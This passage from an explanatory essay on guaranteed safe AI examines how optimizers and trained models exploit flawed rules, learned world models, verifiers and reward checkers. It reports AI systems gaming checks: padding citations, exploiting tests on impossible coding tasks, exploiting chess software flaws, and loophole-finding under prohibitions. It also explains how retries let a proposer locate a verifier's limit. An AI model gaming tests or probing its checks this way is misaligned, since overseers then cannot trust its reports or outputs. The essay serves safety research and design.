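In one of these systems, the goal was to find the cheapest way to fly to a destination. The trained model produced a plan to book a cheaper flight that connected there and skip the final leg. Under the plan, travellers would take only hand luggage, because checked bags go to the final stop, and leave their frequent-flyer accounts off the booking. Nine of the ten amendments on record related to this plan, which suggests that many real amendments rule out strategies close to the same highest-scoring one.

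Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five systems. The best scores came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Later strategies often scored lower and complied more closely with the wording of the prohibitions while using the same mechanism, partly because many prohibitions addressed the visible result of an exploit and not its mechanism. The experiment is also relevant to Armstrong's proposal, because a system that learns general patches has to recognize new members of a harmful class. When trained models reviewed their own loopholes, they flagged only 37% on average.

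The evidence comes from a setup in which a language model interprets written rules inside a simulator that is also a language model. Liu and colleagues did not test formal verification of the rules. A verifier would stop a strategy that breaks a rule but gets through on a generous reading of it, but would accept one that follows the letter of a badly written prohibition.

### Prohibitions and permissions

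A specification can list what is forbidden and accept everything else, or list what is permitted and reject everything else. With prohibitions *B*₁, …, *B*ₖ, the verified set is everything outside all of them, so it is sound only if the prohibitions together cover every unsafe output. With permissions *A*₁, …, *A*ₖ, the verified set is everything inside at least one of them, so it is sound if each permission contains only safe outputs. People can therefore check permissions one at a time, whereas checking each prohibition cannot show that the list is complete.

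Omissions from a list of prohibitions are also harder to notice than omissions from a list of permissions. Users complain when the system refuses a safe plan that someone forgot to permit, but a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until an optimizer uses the dangerous plan it should have banned.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes how an AI might learn permissions from examples. Suppose a person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to some category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also admits −1 and enormous numbers unlike any of the examples. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits too and admits far less. A conservative learner looks for a rule that is fairly simple but accepts as few cases as possible. A list of just the four numbers would be too narrow, because it could never accept anything new.

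The article applies this to an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. After seeing one burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin, the AI may learn to avoid that toxin but still use ricin, and after learning about ricin it may use radioactive iodine. This is the same sequence of patches as in the happiness example. A conservative AI would stay close to the burritos that people had approved, none of which were poisonous, so nobody would need to list the poisons. It would also prefer buying ingredients and cooking them to building a burrito with nanomachines, since its methods should resemble familiar ones too.

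The nearest unblocked strategy argument loses most of its force when an optimizer may choose only from options that people have examined, even though it will still go to the edge of what is permitted. If the engineers had tested the fan at speeds from 1 to 4 and permitted only those, the optimizer would have chosen 4 at once. The profit would have been the same 96 as after four bans, and no ducts would have cracked.

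Some of the argument still applies to conservative concepts, permissions and proof requirements. Arbital warns that a strong optimizer would also search for loopholes in the definition of "conservative", and even a narrow concept may include a few dangerous cases. Approving single actions protects less than approving whole plans, because permitted steps can add up to something harmful. A verifier rejects everything it can't prove safe, but if the specification defines "safe" as the absence of five named harms, the design still depends on a list of prohibitions.

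Permissions also make a system less useful. If the engineers had tested the fan only up to a speed of 3, the profit would have been 91, and they would never learn about a second peak at 12 unless someone tested that speed. The loss is small for routine work but large when the goal is something new, such as a new drug. Arbital suggests letting the AI propose an unfamiliar step for a person to approve, which recovers some of the value but relies on that person's judgement.

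Refusing everything unfamiliar also has to be safe. Massacci, a computer scientist at the University of Trento, points out that the usual argument for denying access by default assumes that denial leaves the system in a safe state. A DNA synthesizer can safely make nothing, but a controller that rejected every heating plan for a hospital in winter would endanger the patients.

### Can ordinary constraints be enough?

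Yudkowsky's argument shows that the next strategy is likely to resemble the last one, but not that it will work as well. Each ban on the fan lowered the profit from the best harmful speed, until a harmless speed was more profitable. Someone who trusts ordinary constraints can argue that the same would happen to far more dangerous plans. For example, an AI that schedules repairs for a power grid might gain something by taking control of the grid, but it would need time, money and access to many computers. Limits on all three would obstruct most versions of the plan, including those nobody had thought of, and would hardly affect the scheduling. Giving the AI a target it can fully meet would also reduce what it could gain from taking control, as a later section explains.

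This reply works well when the harmful plan needs something that the useful one doesn't, but it is much weaker when both use the same means. An AI that runs the whole grid needs access to it, and the heated factory's profitable and dangerous plans both consist of more heat. The reply also depends on the AI's abilities, because an obstacle that makes a plan too difficult for one system may not stop a more capable successor. The constraints therefore need reassessing for each new system, even if the earlier one never got round them.

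A more basic repair is to change the system's objective. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scoring rules, which usually call for a change in the agent's reward, from gaps in the environment, which call for a bug fix or an explicit constraint. A ban leaves the objective unchanged, so profit still rises towards the forbidden region, whereas correcting the objective can move its peak. But *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) observes that reward corrections also tend to be followed by new gaming in respects that nobody was monitoring.

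Experiments with penalties have given mixed results. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a fixed penalty on a language model that had learned to collect reward without properly solving its programming tasks. Larger penalties reduced the cheating rate from 38% to 15% on one set of coding problems outside the model's training and from 14% to 3% on another, and the model kept improving at the real task during training. But when Liu and colleagues made the penalties in their rule systems up to 20 times as large, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still recovered most of the historical ones.

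The difference probably comes from what the penalties covered. In *Countdown-Code*, the penalty applied whenever training detected cheating. Liu and colleagues enlarged the penalties already written into each scoring rule, which has no effect on a strategy that triggers none of them.

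## Learned models and neural network verifiers under search

Few real systems have equations as simple as the heater's. Engineers can instead train a neural network on records of past states, actions and results to predict what happens next. A reviewer cannot check the parameters of such a *learned world model* against a data sheet. The model's accuracy also varies across states and actions, because training reduces the average error on the recorded data but does not limit the error elsewhere.

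If the factory's records stop at an output of 5, as in the example of extremal Goodhart, a network's prediction at 10 depends on how it happens to extend the pattern. Testing the network on records held back from training wouldn't reveal a mistake at 10, since those records stop at 5 too.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that learned its way around a warehouse mostly from the main corridor. The robot finds a rarely visited shortcut that promises a high reward. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive through it, and they never appeared in the data. A robot that kept to its usual routes would not have relied on that prediction.

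### How a planner exploits a learned model

Researchers call this problem *model exploitation*. A planner proposes many action sequences, the model scores them, and the system carries out the highest-scoring one, which then earns less than the model predicted. This is the optimizer's curse again, but the model's errors can be much larger than ordinary noise for sequences unlike the training data.

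Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, measured the gap in a scenario from the video game Doom where the player dodges fireballs from monsters across a room. They recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained networks to predict the next image, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model to survive as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. In early experiments, the controller found two tricks that don't work in the real game. It moved in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing at all in some games, and it could make fireballs vanish as they formed.

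To make the model harder to exploit, they added randomness to its predictions through a setting called the temperature. The table shows the average survival time of controllers trained at each temperature.

| Temperature | Time steps survived in the model | Time steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
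| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect predicted scores did slightly worse than a player who moved at random, who survived for 210 steps. But search does not fully explain the gap between their predicted and actual scores. At a temperature of 0.1, the model's monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so almost any controller would have scored close to the maximum in the model. The result at 1.00 is probably a fairer measure of exploitation, and there the controller scored about a quarter less than predicted. At 1.15, the controller did better than predicted because the added randomness had made the model harder than the game.

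*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) reports the same pattern in simulated robots. The learned models frequently overestimated the reward of the chosen plans, whereas the true equations did not. In a task where a robot has to catch a ball in a cup, the planner often tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The planner exploited model errors most often where two moving bodies touch, because a small change in position there changes the motion abruptly. Many safety limits, such as the pressure at which a pipe bursts, also mark abrupt changes, so models may be hard to learn in the places where safety depends on them.

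Exploitation isn't always large. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when a controller had to swing up a two-link arm, likely because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned after every action, which let it correct for the model's mistakes.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether better models could avoid the problem altogether. It defines a model as exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order. If policies may change over time, the paper proves that every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. Even a highly accurate model can be exploitable, because a tiny error can reverse the order of two policies that are almost equally good. However, an exploitable model does not necessarily lead a planner to a bad policy, since the only reversal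 may be between two mediocre policies that the planner would never choose. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation cannot occur.

Designers face the same problem in *offline optimization*, where they have a fixed set of designs with measured scores and can't test new ones during the search. They typically train a network to predict the score, then search for the design with the highest prediction. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) trains the network not to overestimate unfamiliar designs near the data. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) points out that a designer doesn't need accurate scores as long as the best designs rank highest, and trains the network to rank designs correctly.

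Ranking plans correctly is enough for a model used as an objective, but not for one used to check a safety limit. Suppose three heating plans would bring the room to 75, 85 and 94 degrees, and a model predicts 60, 70 and 79. The ranking is correct, but a verifier that checks these predictions against a limit of 80 degrees would accept all three plans, including the two that exceed it.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

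The usual correction lowers a plan's score wherever the model is likely to be wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward *r* for taking action *a* in state *s* with

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*).

Here *u* estimates how far the model's prediction may be from the truth, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose *u* is never smaller than the model's true error. Yu and colleagues prove that, with a suitable λ, every policy then satisfies

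true return ≥ penalized return in the model.

The two unpenalized returns differ only because the model sometimes predicts a different next state from the real one. Each such step changes the policy's expected future reward by at most a fixed multiple of the model's error at that step. With λ set to this multiple, the condition on *u*, which is a form of soundness, ensures that the penalty subtracts at least as much as the error could have added. The inequality holds for every policy, including the one a search selects, no matter how extensive the search is.

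Computing such a *u* requires knowing the true dynamics, so Yu and colleagues use a heuristic in practice. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a common heuristic is the disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same data. The models should agree where they have plenty of data and disagree where they have little.

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, applied this to a four-legged robot. They trained an ensemble of five predictors on recorded walking data and then trained controllers inside the model with penalties of different strengths (λ). With λ at 0.5 or less, the controllers earned high predicted rewards but failed when tested outside the model, where the robot collided with things or couldn't walk. With λ at 2 or more, they were too cautious, and a value in between worked best. No one could have found that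 value from the predicted rewards alone, because the failing controllers scored well too. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated this setup with its own models and found the same trade-off. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between predicted and simulated reward but lowered the predicted reward.

The penalty gives the planner a second estimate to exploit. Underestimating *u* raises the score *r* − λ*u*, just as overestimating *r* does. Suppose one plan has a predicted profit of 100 and a true profit of 95, and the ensemble's disagreement is 5. Another has a predicted profit of 130 and a true profit of 60, but the models all make nearly the same mistake, so their disagreement is only 2. With λ = 1, the penalized scores are 95 and 128, and the planner picks the worse plan. Models trained on the same records can easily share a mistake.

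Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well such penalties track the true error once policies exploit the model. They compared penalty and error first on data that other policies had collected, then on states visited by policies whose returns the model had greatly overestimated. The rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and true error fell from 0.82 to 0.61 for a simulated two-legged runner but stayed at 0.79 for a one-legged hopping robot. These policies had trained without any penalty, so they were not rewarded for finding states where the penalty was too small. Training with the penalty would reward this, and the correlation might then fall further.

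Even a penalty that ranks errors well may get their size wrong. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the model that Li, Krause and Hutter released. Over 100-step forecasts, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. If the disagreement were a correct standard deviation, about 68% of the errors should have been smaller than it, but only 4.6% were.

Singh found two reasons in the design why the predictors' disagreement understates their error. The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, so they can't disagree about anything the shared part gets wrong. The released program also feeds their average prediction back to all five at every step, so the error accumulates but the disagreement doesn't. When each predictor continued from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%. The disagreement needed multiplying by 6.6 at the first step and by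 31 over 100 steps, so no single value of λ could correct the shortfall throughout. Singh studied one robot and trained no controllers, so the effect on performance is unknown.

When the goal is performance, a penalty that ranks prediction errors correctly but gets their size wrong can still steer the planner away from the worst ones. A safety check needs the size to be right. If a verifier required the predicted temperature plus the disagreement to stay below 80 degrees, a disagreement several times smaller than the actual error would provide little protection. A later section covers conformal methods, which set the size from measured errors.

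### When the constraint is learned

The experiments on exploitation and penalties described above all concern the objective, where the system received a lower reward than it expected. If the safety check is sound, overestimating the reward only reduces performance. An error in a learned safety constraint can do harm, but researchers have tested such errors much less often. Thind and colleagues tested them in learned limits for chemical plants.

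*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) uses a learned world model to plan a simulated robot's movements. The robot has to reach a series of goals in a three-metre square with eight circular hazards, and an episode ends if it enters a hazard. From about 2,000 recorded runs, one network learned to predict the robot's movement and another the distance to the nearest hazard. At every step, the planner looks ten steps ahead for the most rewarding plan that keeps the predicted distance above a chosen margin and doesn't approach that margin too fast. It carries out the first action and plans again. Younger calls a plan certified if a numerical check, rather than a formal proof, shows that it meets the constraint in the learned model and that no small change would improve it.

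With a margin of zero, the planner certified 97% of its steps, but 57% of episodes ended in a hazard. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, a constant risk of about one in 1,200 per step would produce that failure rate. A margin of 0.5 metres cut failures to 7%, but the average reward fell to 0.6, compared with 1.9 at a margin of 0.1 metres.

On a second course with more obstacles, the failure rate fell from 37% with no margin to 13% with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% with a margin of 0.5 metres. With the largest margin, the planner could find no acceptable plan nearby on 26% of its steps. It had no backup controller, so on those steps it had to act on a plan that broke the constraint.

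For margins of at least 0.1 metres, 93% to 98% of the violations came within ten steps of a plan that failed the constraint in the model. A system that stopped or switched to a backup whenever no plan passed might have prevented many of them. Younger doesn't give this breakdown for a margin of zero, so the 57% may include many failures after plans that had passed.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the search contributed, because it has no comparison with randomly chosen plans that pass the same check. Two simpler planners provide limited evidence. When Younger increased the number of candidate plans 128-fold on the first course, their failure rates rose from 23% to 24% and from 18% to 26%, but differences of that size could be due to chance.

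### Rounding errors in verified networks

Some verifiers prove facts about the neural network itself. For example, one might prove that a network controlling the heater never sets an output above 9 when the room is warmer than 70 degrees. The proof typically treats the network as a function of exact real numbers, but a computer runs the network in *floating point*, which stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of each operation.

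Rounding can make a result depend on the order of operations. In double-precision format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can store. The same sum gives 1 when written as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020) found in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that verifiers that ignore rounding can certify false claims, and that an adversary can exploit this systematically. They conclude that a reliable verifier must model rounding accurately or allow for its worst case, both in the network and in the verifier's own calculations.

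According to Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, most verifiers now handle rounding carefully in their own calculations, but they prove bounds for the network in exact arithmetic, not for the deployed network, which also rounds. Szász and colleagues prove that such a bound can be correct for the first and wrong for the second, and none of the leading verifiers they tested was sound for deployed networks. Parallel hardware adds a complication because the order of additions may change from one run to the next, so a single input can have several possible outputs.

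One response is to prove the guarantee for the computation that will actually run, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) does for one kind of certificate. Another is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues mention as a way to make verification sound because its rounding error has a known bound.

In an ordinary network the rounding error is usually tiny, and a little slack in the proved bound would cover it. An optimizer that uses up all the slack removes that protection, and when large numbers nearly cancel, as they did in PILOT4, a tiny relative error can become a large one. Szász and colleagues show that an attacker who knows how a network will run can also make its behaviour differ arbitrarily from that of the verified version. Guaranteed safe AI is not supposed to rely on trust in the system that supplies a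 solution, so when the solution is itself a neural network, the verifier has to withstand this attack too.

### World models written as code

An AI system can also write its world model as a program. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) give a language model rules in plain language, and it writes a program that computes the next state from the current state and an action. Their framework accepts the program only if it runs without breaking any declared *invariants*, conditions that must hold in every state, such as stock never falling below zero. A second language model can review the program.

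They tested this on three small simulated worlds: a software project, an orchard and a queue of patients. The programs matched a hand-written reference exactly in all 24 runs of 20 steps. A language model that directly predicted each next state matched it in none. If each prediction has a chance ε of error, the chance of *n* correct predictions in a row is (1 − ε)^*n*, which is 36% for a 5% error rate and 20 steps. A correct program stays correct for any number of steps.

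The programs also stay accurate far from familiar states. In one of the worlds, Schwoebel and colleagues asked about states ten times larger than usual. The program answered every question correctly, while a neural network trained on 10,000 examples answered none correctly. When the rules are right, a planner gains nothing by moving to states the data doesn't cover. But the 24 runs tested only three programs, one for each world, and the language model was given the complete rules. The experiment is good evidence that AI can translate known rules into code, but it doesn't test whether AI could find the rules of a real factory.

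"Verified" also means less here than in guaranteed safe AI, since a program can satisfy every invariant and still be wrong. When a smaller language model wrote the programs, all of them passed the checks but none handled every case correctly. A program that computes 20 + 6*x* for the heater would satisfy the invariant that more output means more heat and would make no rollout error, but the room would still reach 83 degrees.

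Schwoebel and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the specification of the rules and to perception, the step that turns sensor readings into the program's variables. A planner can exploit both by searching for unsafe plans that the rules predict are safe and, if its actions affect the sensors, by favouring plans that produce readings that indicate safety. However, because the rules are code, a reviewer can read a wrong rule and correct it for every state at once. The method only suits systems whose state people can describe in symbols, such as inventories and schedules, and not those that work directly from camera images.

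Delgrange proposes combining code with learning. A language model would write programs from an agent's observations, a formal verifier would check them, and the agent would keep estimating how reliable its model is in each region. The verifier could then leave the warehouse shortcut uncertified until the robot had enough data about it. This resembles a list of permissions granted based on measured reliability. The proposal is a research agenda without experiments, and it depends on estimating the model's error where data is scarcest.

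## How hard trained AI systems search against a safety check

The heater always ended at its limit because an exact optimizer chose the *argmax*, the highest-scoring permitted output. A trained AI system might not choose the argmax. A language model asked to write a heating plan might produce one much like the plans in its training data, well within the limit, and an error in the world model near 80 degrees would then hurt nobody. How close a system comes to the argmax depends on how its designers connect it to the verifier and what they trained it to do.

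### One proposal, many proposals or a solver

In the simplest design, a trained model makes one proposal, and a backup controller takes over if the verifier rejects it. A *sampling loop*, also called best-of-*n* sampling, draws many proposals from the model and carries out the most profitable one that the verifier accepts. An *explicit solver*, such as a linear programming routine, computes the optimum from the equations for the objective and the limits.

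Suppose a model's proposed heater settings are spread evenly between 0 and 12. The verifier accepts settings up to 10, but the room overheats above 9.52.

| Output carried out | Average slack, as the model computes it | Chance that the room overheats |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted proposal | 30 degrees | 5% |
| Most profitable of 10 accepted proposals | 5.5 degrees | 39% |
| Most profitable of 100 accepted proposals | 0.6 degrees | 99% |
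| Solver's output | 0 degrees | 100% |

Taking the best of a hundred samples works almost as well as a solver here because the heater has only one setting. The gap is much larger for a plan with 100 settings, each between 0 and 1, whose profit is their sum. A random plan earns 50 on average. The best of 1,000 random plans earns about 59 and the best of a million about 64, while a solver sets every setting to 1 and earns 100. In large problems, blind sampling stays far from the optimum unless the proposer already tends to produce good plans.

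Picking the best accepted plan out of 1,000 can still reach a safety limit. If a limit capped the total at 58, that plan would usually lie within half a point of it. Whether the search reaches a limit depends on where the limit lies relative to the proposer's ordinary output.

### What a rejection tells the proposer

Many designs that seem to use a single proposal let the model try again after a rejection. If the system carries out the first plan that passes, it doesn't select for profit, and the heater's risk stays at 5%. But retries can select for plans that the verifier passes by mistake. In the earlier factory example, each plan that would bring the room to 83 degrees had a 0.135% chance of passing. With one attempt and a backup, the risk can't exceed 0.135%. With unlimited attempts, the risk depends on how many of the proposals are safe. If one proposal in 100 is safe, about 12% of the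 first accepted plans are unsafe, and this share rises to the 57% calculated earlier if only one in 1,000 is safe.

The more informative the verifier's replies are, the faster the proposer can find the heater's limit by retrying. Each yes or no lets it halve the range in which the limit can lie, so after ten answers it knows the highest permitted output to within 0.012, which corresponds to 0.07 degrees. Numerical replies are far more informative. Suppose the verifier reports that an output of 12 would give 92 degrees and an output of 8 would give 68. A proposer that guesses the relation is a straight line can then choose the limit, exactly 10, on its third attempt. If a plan has 100 settings, the proposer can't tell from a bare rejection which one to change, but a counterexample that identifies the broken limit narrows the choice considerably.

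The number of calls to the verifier can also understate how much a model has searched. A model that reasons at length before answering can draft a plan, estimate its temperature and revise it many times before submitting it to the verifier. And if developers have trained a model on the verifier's replies, even its first proposal reflects thousands of earlier rejections.

### Reasons to doubt that trained systems maximize

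*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to it, and that the agent need not acquire any interest in reward itself. If an agent earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever made it recognize rubbish and carry it there. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that try to maximize it.

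Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will converge to the optimal policy, but Turner argues that their conditions fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. In the heater example, training can reinforce an output of 10 only if the agent sometimes tries it. An agent that had never gone above 8 might keep repeating settings that had received high reward and never find the limit.

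Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without using a model of the world to plan. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* includes an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Planners that search a learned world model for the highest predicted reward are an obvious example.

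Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent that doesn't meet this definition can still run the heater at 10 because training reinforced that setting, and the room overheats regardless of the agent's motive.

Some researchers object to systems in which one part proposes plans solely to get a high grade from another part, because the proposer gains as much from fooling the grader as from finding a good plan. They would prefer an agent that cares about the factory itself, considers a handful of plans and distrusts grades that look mistaken, which would put much less pressure on a verifier. But developers would have to know how to train such an agent, and one with slightly wrong aims might search just as hard for plans that serve those aims. In any case, the safety argument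 for guaranteed safe AI can't rest on the proposer's motives.

Maier and colleagues argue that the *objective satisfaction assumption*, the belief that a trained model maximizes its objective, is almost surely false. A finite network may be unable to represent the best policy (approximation error). The training data is only a sample of the situations the model will meet (estimation error). Training also stops before it finds the best parameters, often deliberately (optimization error). The model's total shortfall is the sum of these three errors. None of them can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero.

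A system can still get too close to the limit without reaching the maximum. Running the heater at 9.6 yields 96% of the highest verified profit and brings the room to 80.5 degrees. Imperfect optimization protects people only if the slack it happens to leave is larger than the model's error. Despite their finding, Maier and colleagues want developers to limit how hard they optimize.

Imprecision does help in one respect, because it provides a safety margin that disappears as the model becomes more precise. Suppose training rewards the model with the profit from each accepted output and gives nothing for a rejected one, and the model's outputs scatter evenly up to a distance *w* on either side of its target. The best target is then 10 − *w*, because aiming any higher loses more to rejections than it gains in profit. With *w* = 2, the outputs range from 6 to 10 and 12% of them overheat the room.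 With *w* = 0.5 the share is 48%, and with *w* = 0.1 it is 100%.

### Constrained learning and its cost limit

Constrained reinforcement learning addresses the boundary directly. It trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can while its average cost, such as the number of collisions per episode, stays below a limit *d*. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training:

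λ ← max(0, λ + η(*C* − *d*)).

Here *C* is the agent's current average cost and η is a small step size. The multiplier λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. λ can stop changing only if the cost equals the limit, or if λ is zero and the agent stays within the limit without a penalty. This is complementary slackness again, which training reaches by trial and error.

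With the profit of 20*x* − 0.625*x*² from an earlier section, an agent that fully adapts to each λ chooses *x* = 16 − 4.8λ. Training therefore settles at λ = 1.25 and *x* = 10, exactly at the limit, but the temperature swings above and below the limit on the way. If λ starts at zero and η is 0.05, the predicted temperatures in successive rounds are 116, 64, 87, 77 and 81 degrees, so stopping at the wrong moment would leave an agent that breaks the limit. With the lower profit of 10*x* − 0.625*x*², λ falls to zero and the agent settles at 68 degrees.

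Safety Gym, OpenAI's 2019 collection of simulated robot tasks, became a standard test of such methods. Its baseline experiments allowed an average cost, the benchmark's measure of unsafe behavior, of 25 per episode. Agents trained with an adjustable multiplier generally ended near that limit, while unconstrained agents earned more reward but had much higher costs.

This supports the claim that learning systems use up their safety allowance, but it is weaker evidence that they search like an argmax. The multiplier keeps falling as long as any allowance remains, so even a mediocre agent may drift to the limit. The limit also applies to an average, so an agent can meet it while exceeding 25 in many individual episodes, which a proof about each output would not permit.

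The result also depends on where the cost measurements come from. If the agent learned from a real thermometer, it would overheat the room many times during training before settling near an output of 9.52, where the room is really at 80 degrees. If it learned inside the faulty world model, it would settle at an output of 10.

### How much search a flawed score can bear

The best measurements of search pressure come from language models optimized against a learned score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models. Because they could also score the text with the large model, they could see when the text stopped improving.

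They measured the amount of optimization by the *KL divergence*, which expresses how far the optimized system's outputs have moved from the original model's. For best-of-*n* sampling it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. With *d* for the square root of this divergence, the true score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling and
*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

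where α and β depend on the imitation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

In the best-of-*n* formula, the true score rises until *d* = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The decline is slow in terms of samples. If the score peaked at 100 samples, it would take about five million to erase the whole gain. Regressional Goodhart can't fully explain the decline, because Gao and colleagues show that under simple assumptions about the noise, the true score would keep rising. Either something closer to extremal Goodhart also contributed, or the noise didn't fit those assumptions.

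The larger, more capable language model didn't exploit the score more than the smaller one at a given amount of optimization. The model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as the one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between imitated and true score was nearly the same. Both models are small by current standards, so this may not hold at larger sizes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much search a given amount of data can support. Suppose people have compared *M* pairs of responses, the true quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share *p* of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. They prove that no method with a divergence of at most *K* can gain more than

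σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Beyond a certain *K*, only more data can raise this ceiling, and it does so very slowly. In experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 samples per prompt, the best achievable true score closely followed the square root of log *M*, which grows by only 40% over that range. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting *K* grow in step with log(*pM*). For best-of-*n* sampling, the number of samples can then grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. If an operator makes the search 100 times larger without collecting more data, the extra search will probably find errors rather than better outputs.

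The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-*n* methods. In a calculation from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a flawed score overrates some rare, poor outputs. As the number of samples grows to 4,096, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10. A more restricted method, used to represent prompting, can't reach those rare outputs and ends at 0.60.

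The ranking changes when the score overrates an output the model already produces often. The restricted method then ends with a true reward of only about 0.04. Weak search protects against scoring errors on unusual outputs but not on common ones, so a system that makes a single proposal still needs a world model that is accurate for its typical plans.

All these experiments maximize the flawed score itself. A verified system maximizes something else and only has to pass the check, so the formulas don't transfer directly. But the experiments do show that even moderate sampling can find the errors in a learned judgement, and that these errors can outweigh the benefits of further search.

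### Training against automatic checkers

Developers increasingly train language models with rewards from programs that check each answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could measure exactly how a flawed checker affects a model. The model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, citing the features of the situation that decided the outcome. There are 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to work out every correct reason.

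They trained the same model for 150 steps against the exact checker and against several flawed ones. The true score started at 0.73.

| Checker used in training | What it gets wrong | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.87 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores superfluous reasons | 0.67 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons altogether | 0.71 |
| Coarse | Confuses some similar features | 0.81 to 0.84 |

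The model trained on sufficiency scored 0.94 on its own checker. It had learned to cite nearly everything, for instance eight features where three decided the case, because the checker did not penalize padding. This leniency was easy for the model to exploit. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and software, the lenient checker lowered the true score in all ten runs, and in seven the loss was more than two standard errors. The size of the loss varied too much to predict.

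The outcome-only checker failed differently. The model soon gave the right decision every time, so every answer earned full reward, and 137 of the 150 steps provided nothing to learn from. This suggests that rewarding acceptance alone reduces the pressure on a safety verifier, because the push towards the boundary fades once the model's outputs pass reliably. If training also rewards profit, the push continues, and the model can learn to exploit any gap in the verifier that leads to higher profit.

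A more accurate checker reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two language models as graders of medical and scientific answers. One agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgements and the other on 92%. Training against the stronger grader produced less exploitation, but the panel still rejected a noticeable share of the points that the grader newly awarded. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points after training, while the answers gained more citations and legal jargon. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only four right that it had previously missed.

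### Passing the test without doing the task

Software tests are the automatic checks that AI systems face most often, and many have gaps. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a finding by Rajan that for 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, the tests accept at least one incorrect solution. This figure counts the tasks where a model could pass with a wrong solution, not how often models do so. A loop that keeps trying until the tests pass is much more likely to produce such a solution than a model that makes one honest attempt.

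Some models do use such gaps. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which coding agents given impossible tasks often exploited the tests. Cheating is easy to identify on an impossible task because any solution that passes must be false. But the agents also have no honest way to pass, so the rate of cheating on such tasks is weak evidence about ordinary work, where solving the problem may be easier than cheating. Maier and colleagues mention a similar case from 2025, in which reasoning models had to beat a strong chess program. The models often exploited flaws in the game's software once they judged that they couldn't win by legal play.

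Models can also learn this habit from training on tasks that have honest solutions. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), models that should state a general rule often list each example's label instead, which passes the automatic check. As these wrongly accepted answers become more common, the average reward can rise while performance on the intended task declines.

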